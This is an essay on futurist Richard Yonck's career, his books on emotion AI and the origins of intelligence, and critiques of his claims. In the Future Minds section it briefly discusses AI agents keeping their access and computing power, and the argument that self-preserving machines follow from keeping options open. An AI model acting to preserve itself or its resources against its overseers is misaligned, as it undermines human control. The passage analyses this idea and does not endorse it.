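# Richard Yonck: career, books and public views on emotional machines and future AI

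## From computing and science films to futures work, up to 2016

Richard Yonck is a Seattle futurist who studies possible futures and consults, speaks and writes about them. He has published two books about artificial intelligence, *Heart of the Machine* (2017) and *Future Minds* (2020), and a novel, *Mindstock* (2025). He moved into futures work from programming and science films, and for a few years was contributing editor for computing and AI at *The Futurist* magazine.

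In his books and interviews, Yonck discusses questions that AI researchers dispute, such as whether anyone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work, and what would follow from superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. He also discusses alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit what people intend and value. He writes as a generalist, not a laboratory scientist. His views are of interest partly because he put emotion at the centre of machine intelligence, and partly because he has been making forecasts in print since the early 2010s, long enough for readers to check some of them.

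### What a futurist does

In 2017 Yonck told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that some events are more predictable than others, so people are mistaken to think that nobody can know anything about the future. This was one of two mistakes about his work that he described. The earth's orbit and the tides are very reliable, while other developments are much less so. A planner who accounts for the difference can prepare for several outcomes without overspending on any of them.

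Futurists mostly speak of futures in the plural, while other people imagine a single fixed future. They distinguish between possible futures, which could happen, probable futures, which are likely to happen, and preferable futures, which somebody wants. Foresight is the practice of mapping all of these to guide choices made now.

His example was a person in their twenties who realises they will retire one day and starts saving at once instead of waiting until their fifties. A poor old age and a comfortable one are both possible, living long enough to retire is probable, and comfort is preferable. Saving early makes comfort more likely. At 5 per cent a year, a dollar saved at 25 grows to about $7 by 65, while a dollar saved at 55 grows to about $1.60.

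That example is easier to forecast than most of Yonck's subjects, though, because actuaries have long records of how many people reach 65 and savers have long experience of compound interest. Forecasters have no such records for when a new technology will arrive, so calling an outcome "probable" depends much more on their own judgment.

Futures work is a fairly young occupation. In Steve Fisher's 2026 podcast episode *The Mind at the End of the Universe with Richard Yonck*, Yonck traced it to the American think tanks that followed the Second World War, where planners had to guess what technology would look like by the time a large military project was finished. He mentioned Herman Kahn of the RAND Corporation and credited Ted Gordon and Roy Amara with early methods that futurists still use. Companies later took up the practice. The oil firm Shell had already written scenarios, or accounts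 of different ways events might go, when the first oil embargo struck in the 1970s, and Yonck said it came through better than many competitors because it had them ready.

Yonck thought the label "futurist" had gone out of fashion by the 1990s or 2000s, and that people in the field preferred "foresight analyst" or "trend spotter". He complained cheerfully that every barista and prompt engineer on LinkedIn is now a futurist. The title requires no licence or examination, which is a reason to look at how Yonck came to use it.

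### Programming, film school and a consultancy

Yonck told GeekWire that the first computer he used, at age 12, was a Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) PDP-11, a minicomputer far smaller and cheaper than the mainframes of the day. According to Grupo BCC's *Richard Yonck*, a speakers' agency biography, he began learning to program the year Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* appeared. Toffler argued in the bestseller that change had begun to come faster than people could absorb it.

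Yonck told Fisher that he read the book when it came out, which he recalled as 1971 (the first edition is from 1970). He said he would swear he came across the word "futurist" in it, but that he might be imagining this. Everyone around him was advising him to specialise. In his teens he discovered that some people work as generalists, and he took that as permission to do the same.

Champions Speakers, another agency, says Yonck then completed an MA with honours in film, video and media production at the London Film School in 1983. A third agency says he spent more than a decade as a writer, editor and videographer of science programmes at Crosswind Productions, and more than 30 years as a systems analyst and programmer at Acumen Computer Services. It also says he has led his own firm, Intelligent Future Consulting, since 2007.

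The film degree, the two employers, the lengths of service and the founding year come only from the agencies, which write biographies to win bookings. Yonck supported the general outline when he told Fisher that he came up through science writing, including science education programmes and magazine cover stories.

The dates also show that these jobs can't all have been consecutive. Only 24 years separate 1983 from 2007, too few for three decades at Acumen, let alone another at Crosswind. Either he held some of the jobs at the same time, as freelancers often do, or the programming began before film school or continued alongside the consultancy. According to a 2015 author note, he had been guiding businesses through changing technology for "over two decades", which would put the start of that work at least twelve years before the consultancy's supposed start. In 2017 he told GeekWire he had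 more than 25 years in futures, computing and media combined. The longer figures make sense only if they include the computing work.

Grupo BCC links Yonck's change of direction to the digital convergence of the 1980s and 1990s, when film, sound and text moved from separate equipment onto computers. Yonck worked in both film and computing, so he had a good view of the change. The agency says he took up futures work partly because he saw what it did to people whose skills were tied to the old equipment.

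### The World Future Society and *The Futurist*

The World Future Society, which marked its fiftieth anniversary in 2016, was a membership organisation and for a long time the main meeting place in the United States for professional futurists and interested amateurs. After Edward Cornish died in 2019, the foresight firm AAI Foresight recorded that he had founded the society, been its first president and edited its magazine, *The Futurist*. Cornish had been a science writer too. In *The Search for Foresight*, published in the magazine in 2007, he remembered a job writing features on science, natural history and geography as "like paradise", before unexpected events turned him towards the future.

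*The Futurist* came out every two months from 1967. The University of Michigan Library describes it as a clearinghouse of ideas and says it took no position on what the future would or should be like. Its contributors included Isaac Asimov, Buckminster Fuller, Al Gore, Newt Gingrich and Gene Roddenberry, the creator of *Star Trek*.

This openness produced a very mixed set of forecasts in the World Future Society's annual selection. In *Outlook 2014*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks expects factory robots to work beside people instead of replacing them, while Geordie Rose, a maker of quantum computers, expects such machines to approach true consciousness within 10 to 15 years. Paul Saffo expects smartphones to disappear by 2030 in favour of devices that people wear or have implanted. In the previous year's edition, *Outlook 2013* (2012), reposted by the blog Astraea, the editors wrote that the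 forecasts were meant to provoke thought and inspire action, not to predict, a fair aim that nonetheless makes it hard to fault anyone for a wrong forecast.

The society also had a journal for its professional members, *World Future Review*, which Yonck's author page at Salon lists among the places that have published him. By 2016 the journal had left the society and was published by SAGE, an academic publisher. Its editor, the political scientist James Dator, wanted articles about futures studies as a discipline rather than about possible futures for society. AAI Foresight (2016) reported that several members of the journal's editorial board still hoped it would gain enough recognition for its articles to count towards academic tenure. Writing for it reached fellow professionals but did not have the academic standing of publishing in an established scientific journal.

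Champions Speakers dates Yonck's appointment as contributing editor to 2011. The end date is harder to establish because the title stayed in use after the magazine closed. The biography that accompanied *Heart of the Machine*, which the bookseller Hugendubel reproduces, gives the role in the present tense. So does the introduction to an interview five years later in *The Rise and Rise of Homo Tempus* (Hawkins, 2022). Yet in 2018 Yonck called himself a "former" contributing editor in the University of Houston's *Foresight Certificate Program Grad's New Book Captures the Heart of Our Future*, and Salon's note uses the past tense.

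The magazine stopped regular publication with its December 2014 issue. Technical.ly's *World Future Society is bringing back its flagship magazine, 'The Futurist'* (2015) announced a new issue for that July, another for the end of the year and a full relaunch in early 2016. According to Mondo Times, a media directory, the summer 2015 issue was the last. Yonck therefore held the post for about four years at most, and later biographies that describe him as still holding it are out of date.

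At the society's conference in Washington in July 2016, a board member told members that the society had suspended the magazine for financial reasons and that a private online network would replace it as their main benefit. The society then had almost 3,000 members. Many of those present objected that they now had nothing to hand to prospective recruits, and the society soon began raising money for several ideas from members, including bringing back the magazine.

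### Enhanced athletes and asteroid mines

One of Yonck's articles for the magazine, "On Being Human in a Transhuman Future", appeared in the November–December 2012 issue. "Transhuman" refers to people who have used technology to go beyond the body's ordinary limits. According to the World Future Society's summary, Yonck starts with Oscar Pistorius, the South African sprinter who ran on two prosthetic legs at the London Olympics that summer. He argues that as prosthetics, gene therapy and nanomedicine improve, more athletes will have enhanced bodies and a decisive advantage over everyone else. In time they might hold a separate Olympics, with feats of strength, speed and endurance that no unenhanced athlete could match.

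The summary's claim that Pistorius "far outpaced" his able-bodied rivals is wrong. He reached the semi-final of the 400 metres and finished last in it. The error may be the society's rather than Yonck's, and the argument can still hold, because it depends on where the technology is heading. But the summary's only present-day evidence shows just that Pistorius could compete at the Olympics.

Yonck also wrote four pieces for Scientific American's blog network. One introduced optocapacitance, a new variation on using light to control brain cells. Another discussed a forecast in a Europol report that the first "online murder", a killing carried out through hacked equipment, would probably happen before the end of 2014. The year ended without a confirmed case. A third asked whether the universe came from nothing, after a team working in Antarctica announced in March 2014 that it had found traces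 of gravitational waves from the first moments after the Big Bang. Within a year, a joint analysis with scientists from the Planck satellite showed that dust in our galaxy could account for the signal.

The fullest example of Yonck's forecasting from these years is *The Dawn of the Space Mining Age*, published in Scientific American in 2015. Congress had just passed a law allowing American citizens to recover resources from space and profit from them. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids nations to claim the Moon or any other celestial body, but Yonck argued that its drafters were concerned with nuclear weapons and gave little thought to commerce. He compared the miners to fifteenth-century explorers, whose backers would not have paid for the voyages without hope of a return.

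He also argued that if everyone consumed as Americans do, humanity would need four Earths, and he doubted that thrift or efficiency could close the gap. Miners could bring platinum and other precious metals back to Earth. They could also use iron, hydrogen and oxygen in orbit for ships, habitats and life support, avoiding the great cost of launching those materials from Earth.

Yonck repeated an estimate that a platinum-rich asteroid 90 feet across might be worth $50 billion. He also cited a study for the Keck Institute for Space Studies, which found that a spacecraft could bring a 500-tonne asteroid into high lunar orbit by 2025, and reported that the firm Deep Space Industries planned to manufacture in space with asteroid materials by the 2020s. To his credit, he disclosed that two of the study's authors belonged to Planetary Resources, which hoped to mine asteroids. He did not consider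 how putting $50 billion worth of platinum on the market would affect its price. He closed by saying that only time would tell whether the industry would take off, though the subtitle said this would happen "sooner than you might think".

Asteroid mining did not come soon. A blockchain software company bought Planetary Resources in 2018, and a space firm bought Deep Space Industries a few months later. Space Today's *The Asteroid Boom* treats these events as comedy. By the end of 2025, there was still no captured asteroid in lunar orbit. Yonck had relied largely on people with a stake in asteroid mining for his view of the timing. He was more accurate about the law, expecting other countries to copy the American act, as Luxembourg did in 2017 and Japan in 2021. Legislatures could act quickly because passing a law took few resources, while the companies needed machinery and patient investors.

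### Training and professional standing

Yonck had practised foresight for some years before he trained in it formally. The University of Houston, one of the few American universities with a programme in the subject, confirms that he completed its professional certificate. Only Champions Speakers gives the year, 2014. Yonck told the university that foresight is one of the dominant characteristics of the human species, because ancestors who could anticipate patterns and cycles in their surroundings were better at surviving. He later built on this idea in *Future Minds*.

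The agencies also list him as a board member and treasurer of the Association of Professional Futurists, and Champions Speakers dates his appointment to 2017. The association held its gathering in Seattle that year, with speakers from Boeing, the Gates Foundation and the University of Washington. GeekWire noted that Yonck was taking part.

By then he had finished the book he had been working on since at least 2015, when his author note at Scientific American gave its title as "Emotional Machines". He used the same title for a talk at the World Future Society's 2016 conference. "Emotion was our first interface," he told the audience, according to AAI Foresight, and he argued that people should make their machines more like themselves instead of becoming more like their machines.

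## Heart of the Machine and the case for emotion in computers, 2017

Yonck's book, previously titled "Emotional Machines", came out on 7 March 2017 as *Heart of the Machine: Our Future in a World of Artificial Emotional Intelligence*. According to the chapter list in the Sacramento Public Library catalogue, its three parts cover the road to affective computing (the branch of computer science that builds systems to detect, respond to or simulate emotion), the machines that came out of it, and the future, with chapters on robot lovers and AI in the family. GeekWire called the book "a best-seller in two Amazon categories", which is more exact than "bestseller" because Amazon ranks books separately in thousands of categories, many of them small.

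### Why a computer might need emotions

Yonck made the case most concisely in *Building Our Emotionally Intelligent Future*, an American Mensa article he wrote shortly before the book came out. It opens with an android called Alexa Prime hosting *The Tonight Show*, then goes back to the 1990s and Rosalind Picard, the electrical engineer at MIT's Media Lab who founded affective computing.

Picard had worked on many kinds of AI and kept seeing the software fail when conditions went beyond what its designers had expected. She concluded that the systems could not direct their attention by ranking some things as more important than others and changing that ranking from moment to moment, as people and other animals do without noticing.

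Picard asked psychologists, vision experts and other researchers how brains manage it, and found that emotion was linked to attention, memory and assigning value. She recalled on the computing podcast ACM ByteCast that she chose the word "affective" to avoid saying "emotion", which she thought would ruin her career. She told Yonck that computers had no feeling that anything mattered, and that they would need a "weighting function" to help people.

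Suppose a household robot is loading a dishwasher when smoke drifts in from the next room. A person would feel alarm, forget the plates, look for the fire and remember the episode for years. Unless the robot has something that works like alarm, it will keep loading the dishwasher.

The neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose work the book cites, provided some of the best evidence that emotion serves this purpose in people. In the 1990s he described patients with damage to the front of the brain who scored well on intelligence tests but had lost much of their emotional response. They could list the pros and cons of a choice at length and then choose disastrously or not at all.

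The argument is weaker when it moves from people to machines. Emotion may be how evolution solved the problem of setting priorities, but it need not be the only solution. For decades, chess programs ranked moves with a scoring formula. In June 2017, three months after Yonck's book appeared, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its central operation, which they called attention, calculates how much weight to give each part of the input when interpreting the others, though nobody designed it as an emotion.

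Yonck's claim is flexible, because he wrote that emotion in computers "or an analog thereof" could be critical to higher machine intelligence. If any mechanism for ranking what matters counts as an analogue, he is right, but then he is claiming only that a capable machine needs priorities. If the analogue has to resemble fear or desire more closely, the progress of AI since 2017 counts against him. The notes to his later appearance on the podcast Crazy Wisdom again describe emotions as a means of setting priorities and signalling what matters.

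He also made a simpler argument, from his 2016 talk, that does not depend on how brains work. He argued that designers had already moved towards touch, gesture and voice to suit people, and that emotion, "perhaps our most natural form of communication", would come next. As evidence that people benefit from machines with some emotional awareness, he cited a study in which students taught with a physical robot did better on tests than students who had a software voice, an on-screen character or no tutor. But as he describes it, the study tested the effect of the tutor having a body, so it doesn't show that reading or expressing emotion made the difference.

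### How a toy reads a child's mood

Artificial emotional intelligence, or emotion AI, is the industry's name for systems that read, respond to and imitate human emotion. The publisher's description of *Heart of the Machine*, which the bookseller Booktopia reproduces, begins with a robotic stuffed animal that can read and respond to a child's emotional state. Most of Yonck's other examples use the same basic method.

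Say a child's tower of blocks has just fallen over. A camera in the child's toy takes a picture, and software finds the face and measures the brows, eyelids and corners of the mouth. A microphone could add the pitch and speed of the child's voice. A sensor in the toy's paw could measure skin conductance, which rises when people sweat under stress or excitement. A motion sensor would also help, since a child's mood affects whether they hug a toy or throw it.

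The software turns these signals into numbers and passes them to a model trained on a large collection of faces or voices that people had labelled "happy", "sad", "angry" and so on. During training, the model's makers adjusted it until its answers mostly matched the labels. For this child, it might give 60 per cent to sad, 30 per cent to angry and 10 per cent to neutral. The toy responds to the highest-scoring emotion by speaking softly and suggesting building the tower again. Then it takes another reading to check whether the child's expression has changed.

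The labels are the weak point because the people who label photographs usually see only the photograph. The model learns which faces look sad to strangers, but has no information about what the people pictured felt. The toy may therefore try to console a child who is scowling with concentration and enjoying the game.

Picard told MIT News early on that some research on such systems had reached 80 per cent accuracy in telling three emotions apart. Blind guessing would be right about a third of the time, so the systems were detecting real differences, but distinguishing three emotions in a laboratory is much easier than reading emotions in a playroom. Yonck told the business software company SAP, for its article *Empathy*, that the technology worked best under controlled conditions and that noise, poor lighting and odd camera angles still caused trouble.

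The stuffed animal tries to detect emotion and imitates sympathy, neither of which requires it to feel anything. Yonck bases his near-term forecasts on detection and imitation and treats feeling as speculation. In the American Mensa article, he warns that emotional awareness in a device does not mean it can experience feelings, which may require a higher level of consciousness. He told SAP that machines were "still a long way off" from that. Some readers missed the distinction. *Library Journal* defined affective computing as technology that can "read, interpret, replicate, and experience emotions", although no machine was known to experience them.

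Yonck suggests that emotion could help to produce consciousness in machines, and also that machines may need consciousness before they can feel. This seems circular unless he means different things by "emotion". A machine might first have a working substitute for emotion that sets its priorities, then become conscious partly because of it, and only then have feelings. He answers "perhaps" to the question of whether this will happen, and offers no test for whether it has.

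### Uses and dangers

Yonck describes many uses for emotion AI. Teachers might use it to improve learning and memory and to spot autism early. Military researchers were looking for ways to treat or prevent post-traumatic stress, depression and substance abuse, while police and intelligence agencies hoped to recognise criminal intent. Japan, with many old people and a shrinking workforce, was investing in robots that could lift patients, guide physiotherapy and keep lonely people company.

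Companies were already selling emotion-reading systems to advertisers, who used them to see, frame by frame, where viewers smiled or lost interest. Affectiva, a Massachusetts company that grew out of the Media Lab, claimed to have tested more than 20,000 advertisements and similar items on about 5 million faces.

SAP describes a modest but useful version, a call-centre system at the insurer MetLife. The software warns an agent when a customer's voice keeps rising in pitch or when the two people talk over each other. MetLife, using its own figures, credited the system with improving customer satisfaction by 13 per cent and the rate at which agents solved a problem on the first call by 3.5 per cent. The software's task is easier than the toy's because an agent can act on a raised voice without knowing exactly what the caller feels.

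Yonck's worries come from the same abilities. Emotions affect perception, memory and decisions before deliberate reasoning begins, so a system that can read and provoke them can influence people in ways they may not notice. He gave SAP the example of a car seller whose software reads the buyer's slightest reaction and immediately changes its script. He said the buyer would probably get a worse deal than in the past. A review quoted by the literary agency Mohrbooks describes another of the book's examples, in which a shop assesses a customer's posture, mood and purchase history, then projects images of that customer wearing clothes they are likely to want.

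The publisher's description goes further, to surveillance and "mass control". Manipulating one car buyer requires only a good guess and a motive, but mass control would also require cameras or microphones almost everywhere and an authority able to act on the readings. Yonck thought the sensors would come. In *Future Reflections on the Developing Emotion Economy*, he imagined networks of cameras reading expression, posture and heart rate across a town, and clothes with enough sensors in the fabric to reveal body language.

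He wrote that essay for the blog of Affectiva, a company that sold emotion AI. In it, he set privacy "aside for the moment" and worried that public concern might lead to "regulation overreach". His Mensa article, by contrast, listed threats to privacy, autonomy and free will that society would have to address.

### The emotion economy

Yonck expected a market he called the emotion economy, an ecosystem of emotionally aware devices, software and services on which other people would build further products, much as the computer industry grew up around the microchip. Besides chips, the internet needed standards and networks that took engineers decades to develop, and he expected emotion AI to need the same. He suggested that standards for recording emotions should allow for a future in which sharing the recordings is popular entertainment.

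To show the scale, Yonck cited a 2015 forecast by the research firm MarketsandMarkets that the affective computing market would grow from $9.3 billion that year to $42.5 billion in 2020. This implied growth of about 35 per cent a year and a market worth about $31 billion in 2019.

A later report from the same firm, which SAP cites, put the 2019 market at $22.2 billion, nearly 30 per cent below that path. If both reports measured the same thing, the market had grown by about 24 per cent a year since 2015. They may not have, because the total depends heavily on whether a firm counts only software that identifies emotions or also includes the cameras, wearables and call-centre systems around it. The later report still forecast $90 billion by 2024, which requires growth of about 32 per cent a year, almost the same rate as in the firm's earlier forecast.

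Yonck relied on these estimates, which were not his own, and added that several other reports agreed. Agreement among such firms is weak support, since they sell reports to companies that hope to enter the market. Yonck was more careful than the firms about timing, and warned in the Affectiva essay that expectations might exceed reality and bring on an "emotion AI winter", in which companies and governments would cut investment before interest revived.

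Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver-monitoring systems, bought the face-reading company Affectiva in 2021 for $73.5 million, a small price for a leader in a market supposedly worth tens of billions a year. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would withdraw the emotion-reading feature from its face analysis service, partly because experts could not agree on what "emotions" were.

### Reviewers on the book

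The inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed the book for *The New York Times Book Review* in *How we'll end up merging with our technology* (2017), calling Yonck "a sure-footed guide" with a sense of humour. He enjoyed a scene in which a father forbids his daughter to marry a robot. He also endorsed Yonck's conclusion that merging with superintelligent AI is people's best strategy for a good outcome. Kurzweil noted that he had argued the same himself, and he had done so for years, so his praise partly reflects a view he already held.

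He was especially taken with Yonck's argument about stone tools. Early hominids passed on the difficult skill of making them for over 3 million years, most of that time without language. Yonck proposes that they taught each other through emotional expression, and that emotion therefore helped technology begin. *The Machine of Life*, a scornful review of several books on the digital future in the Washington Free Beacon, says the reviewer gave up on Yonck at this same argument. It accuses him of treating cavemen's tools as proof that emotional machines are coming. A teacher's frown or smile might well have helped an apprentice toolmaker, but expressions leave no fossils, so the idea is hard to test. Even if it is true, it is about how people learn and doesn't help an engineer decide what a computer needs.

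The neurologist Richard Cytowic also gave the book a hostile review in the *New York Journal of Books*. He objected that Yonck presents decades-old research as new, calling affective computing "relatively new" twenty years after Picard's book on it. He found the text rambling and badly in need of an editor, and compared the future it describes to *The Jetsons*. He also listed errors, including Yonck's statement that people still find it hard to define emotions or account for them.

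The complaint about novelty is fair as a criticism of the wording, though Yonck openly dates the field to the 1990s in his Mensa article. Cytowic is less convincing when he finds it odd to cite Damasio's work from 1994, because old evidence can still be good and this is some of the best Yonck has. Yonck was right that emotion is hard to define, since psychologists were arguing about the definition then and still are.

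*Library Journal* recommended the book and considered its main strength to be its account of past and present research, the part Cytowic liked least. It highlighted robotic animals that comfort people with dementia and systems that help doctors learn what triggers stress. Joshua New of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, wrote a short notice that describes the book's argument but hardly judges it.

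A paperback followed in April 2020 with a foreword by Rana el Kaliouby, who co-founded Affectiva and was its chief executive at the time. She knew the technology as well as anyone, and her company stood to gain if readers believed in the emotion economy. The endorsements on Booktopia include hers and one from the chief science officer of Beyond Verbal, which sold software for detecting emotion in voices.

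### Faces, law and chatbots

The most serious scientific challenge to emotion AI came between the two editions. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, which reviewed research on whether people in a given emotional state reliably make the expected face, whether that face is specific to the emotion, and whether the pattern holds across cultures and situations. Angry people scowl more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else. People also scowl when they are concentrating or confused, or when they have a stomach ache.

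Barrett had already discussed companies that were trying to read emotions from faces in *Emotion economy*, a note to her 2017 book *How Emotions Are Made*. One of her co-authors in 2019 was Stacy Marsella, the computer scientist who told SAP that mapping expressions to mental states was "starting to pay off to some extent". That remark is consistent with their paper, since a cue can improve a guess without being reliable enough to judge a person by. An advertiser can tolerate many wrong readings when averaging thousands of viewers, but a job applicant may be misread in their only interview.

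This weakens Yonck's confidence in detection more than his general case for emotion in computers. In the Affectiva essay, he described technologies that were fast becoming able to accurately read whatever people feel, and he expected more sensors and data to improve them. More data will not help much if the labels are wrong or if the same scowl accompanies several emotional states. Combining the face with voice, words and knowledge of the situation is more promising, because people rely on context too.

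European lawmakers gave similar reasons when they restricted the technology. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as faces and voices, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety purposes. The Act's preamble cites the systems' limited reliability, lack of specificity and difficulty working across cultures and situations. Much of the classroom use that Yonck hoped for is therefore illegal in the EU, although a doctor may still use such a system to help diagnose autism. Yonck had predicted that regulation might set the field back but was unlikely to block it entirely, and so far he has been right.

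Because the Act defines emotion recognition by biometric data, the ban does not cover a chatbot that infers a user's mood from typed words. People now have most of their emotional dealings with machines through chatbots. In *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, Tuschling and Weber-Guskar distinguish the history of how engineers gave computers the ability to recognise emotion from the history of how users became attached to their devices. Yonck's articles from this period focus on cameras, voices and wearable sensors, but users' attachment has grown fastest around systems that mostly reply in text.

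In a 2025 study, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and dependent than text users, but the difference shrank among heavy users. In a companion study of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations, Jason Phang and colleagues found that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges.

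These results support Yonck's expectation that people would bond with machines that imitate feeling, and his warning that this would make some people vulnerable. They do not settle whether the chatbot caused the harm. The researchers randomly assigned participants to versions of the chatbot, but participants decided how long to talk, and lonely people may have talked more.

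## Future Minds and his view of AI risk, 2020 to 2022

Yonck's second book, *Future Minds*, came out on 17 March 2020. In *Heart of the Machine* he had considered what emotion might do for a computer. In the new book he asked why the universe contains intelligence at all, and suggested that intelligence may be an expected product of how the universe works.

Yonck's argument starts from the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that the total entropy of an isolated system (roughly, its disorder) never falls. Order can still grow in one place if disorder increases enough elsewhere. For every particle of visible light the Earth absorbs from the Sun, it emits about 20 particles of infrared, which together carry the same energy in a more scattered form. This allows complexity to grow locally, and Yonck traces that growth from the first stars to cells, brains, civilisations and computers.

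Physics permits intelligence, but it is much harder to show that physics makes it likely. Life began within roughly the Earth's first billion years, which suggests that life may start easily. A species that could build telescopes took more than 4 billion years to appear, and we know of only one. We can infer little about the odds from its appearance here, because anyone who asks about them must live on a planet where intelligence evolved. Yonck needs a second example from another planet, which astronomers haven't found.

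### Bacteria, people and chatbots

Yonck defines intelligence as an emergent system's ability to respond to its environment so as to improve its conditions, perpetuate itself and maximise its future freedom of action. The website Conversational Leadership quotes this definition. An emergent system's behaviour comes from many parts interacting, as an ant colony's does. Its future freedom of action is the range of things it will still be able to do.

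The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims straight for about a second, tumbles, and heads in a random new direction. It tumbles less often when the sugar around it is increasing, so it drifts towards food. This improves its conditions and gives it the energy to divide and to do more than a starved bacterium could. It therefore has a little intelligence under Yonck's definition, which suits a book in which he looks for a continuous history from simple matter to minds. But the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can respond to starvation by turning into a dormant spore, which may survive for years and does almost nothing. It perpetuates itself by giving up its freedom of action, and Yonck's definition has no rule for which of the two should take priority.

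Learning to drive and saving for retirement fit the idea of keeping options open. But people also deliberately close off options when they marry, have children or take monastic vows, and using any option means giving up others.

By Yonck's definition, a simple chatbot is arguably less intelligent than *E. coli*, even if it can prove theorems. It responds to its environment, which is text, and can solve hard problems there, but it has no conditions of its own to improve and does not try to continue when the user closes the window. An AI agent, a model that uses tools to pursue a task for hours, fits the definition better because it may need to keep its access and computing power to finish the task.

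Yonck's definition of intelligence is a problem because it combines an ability with a motive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) Yonck cites, argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. A brilliant machine might be indifferent to its own survival. Yonck would not count such a machine as fully intelligent, so self-preserving machines look inevitable partly because of how he defines intelligence.

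### The physics behind the definition

Yonck took the phrase about freedom of action from the physicist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross, and credited him. Jeff Robbins, formerly of Rutgers University, confirms this in *The Intelligence Factor* (IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2022), the longest critical discussion of the book. *Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013), where the idea originated, proposed a physical link between intelligence and entropy.

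A stretched rubber band pulls back because its tangled molecules have many more possible arrangements when the band is short. Physicists call this an entropic force. Wissner-Gross and Freer counted future paths instead of present arrangements. Suppose a system has eight equally likely paths over the next ten seconds from one position, but only two from another. The entropy of the paths is proportional to the logarithm of their number, which is about 2.1 for eight and 0.7 for two. A causal entropic force would push the system towards the position with eight. In symbols,

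F = T ∇S(X, τ)

where S is the entropy of all the paths that start at X and last for a time τ, ∇S points in the direction in which that entropy rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the push.

They simulated four systems under this force. A particle moved to the centre of its box. A cart swung a hanging pole upright and balanced it. A disc knocked a smaller disc into a narrow tube, which freed a third disc stuck inside. Two discs in separate compartments pulled on a string together and brought an object within reach. They modelled the last two on tests of tool use and cooperation in animals. Wissner-Gross told the news service Inside Science that the software "self-determines what its own objective is". In Edge's *Intelligence As a Property*, he described tool use, cooperation and upright walking as side effects of a deeper process that maximises future freedom of action.

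But the programmers had supplied the objective of keeping as many futures open as possible, and had built puzzles whose solutions opened more of them. Animals often want something more specific. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis pointed out in *The New Yorker* in 2013 that an ape offered a grape or a piece of cucumber takes the grape rather than waiting to keep its options open. No one has found such a force in nature. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that a real agent might estimate it by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world, but then learning the model would be much of the intelligence.

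The physicist Kappen (2013) raised the main technical objection in *Comment*, where he calculated that the force should be zero in examples like theirs. If a counter moves one square left or right with each toss of a coin, ten tosses allow 1,024 different paths from every square on an endless board. No square offers more futures than another, so there is no force in either direction. Kappen showed that the force is also zero in any other case where the random jolts are equally strong everywhere.

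Wissner-Gross and Freer had relied on the edges of the allowed region to make some positions better than others. Kappen replied that this would work if the walls absorbed the particle and ended its path, but the walls in their examples bounce it back. He allowed that the explanation might hold for the tool and cooperation results if some variables were hidden from the observer, but not for the particle or the pole. His objection to the explanation leaves open why the simulations behaved as they did. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, wrote that he had published the main relations a decade earlier, and called the central claim "only partially true".

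Yonck's idea has better support from decision theory. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in many decision problems, the best strategy for most possible goals tends to keep options open. Similarly, a traveller who hasn't chosen a destination does well to stay near a railway junction. Freedom of action is therefore useful for many goals, and no new physical force is needed to explain why, but the proof does not show that intelligence is a product of physics.

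### *Homo tempus*

Yonck calls people *Homo tempus*, or "time man", because he thinks the ability to place themselves mentally in the past and future distinguishes human intelligence. He told Hawkins that the term refers to a cognitive difference, not a separate species like *Homo erectus*, and that he took the idea from the psychologist Endel Tulving.

Tulving used the term "autonoetic" (self-knowing) for the awareness that the person who lived through a past event is the same one who exists now and will exist tomorrow. You need it to relive the lesson in which you learned that Paris is the capital of France, but not to know the fact itself. One of Tulving's patients, K.C., lost his memory of every episode of his life after a motorcycle accident. He still knew plenty of facts, but when Tulving asked what he would be doing the next day, his mind was blank. Brain scans later supported the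 connection between remembering past events and imagining future ones by showing that both activate much of the same network.

Yonck calls mental time travel "an utterly unique ability of our species", which goes further than the evidence. *Time in mind* (2026), a review from Cambridge's psychology department, argues that studies of crows, jays, octopuses and their relatives challenge that claim. In a well-known 2007 experiment, western scrub jays stored food in a room where they had learned they would get no breakfast. This behaviour might come from foresight or from a simpler learned rule, and jays can't report what they imagine. But Thomas Suddendorf, who helped coin the term "mental time travel", maintained in an interview with Bhattacharya (2023), *The human mind is a virtual time machine*, that the ability to think about the future does make humans unique. It would be more defensible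 for Yonck to claim that people do it to an unmatched degree.

He also sees mental time travel as a major driver of early tool use. In the book he dates edged stone tools to as early as 3.4 million years ago, but the evidence from that time is marks on animal bones in Ethiopia, which some researchers attribute to trampling. The oldest known tools, from Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. The difference is small, but nobody can tell from a sharpened stone how far ahead its maker was thinking.

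### Growing together with machines

Yonck argues that people and technology have evolved together since the time of stone tools. This is the subject of his talk "How technology transforms human intelligence", which the agency All American Speakers says is about "the greatest partnership of all time". He gave it at TEDxSnoIsleLibraries, a local series near Seattle, although CounterPunch, the magazine that published Hawkins's interview, calls it a TED Talk. Local organisers run TEDx events with general guidance from TED, according to Sno-Isle Libraries Foundation's *Impact*. The talk's title suggests that he gave it at the 2016 event, whose theme was "Transformations".

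Robbins disputes the partnership in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine. He argues that if technology is becoming more ordered, the second law of thermodynamics requires more disorder elsewhere, and that "elsewhere" includes most of humanity. In his view, a small group of insiders gains freedom of action while everyone else loses skills and becomes dependent. He describes a first-grader who knows his arithmetic but asks Alexa what five minus three is.

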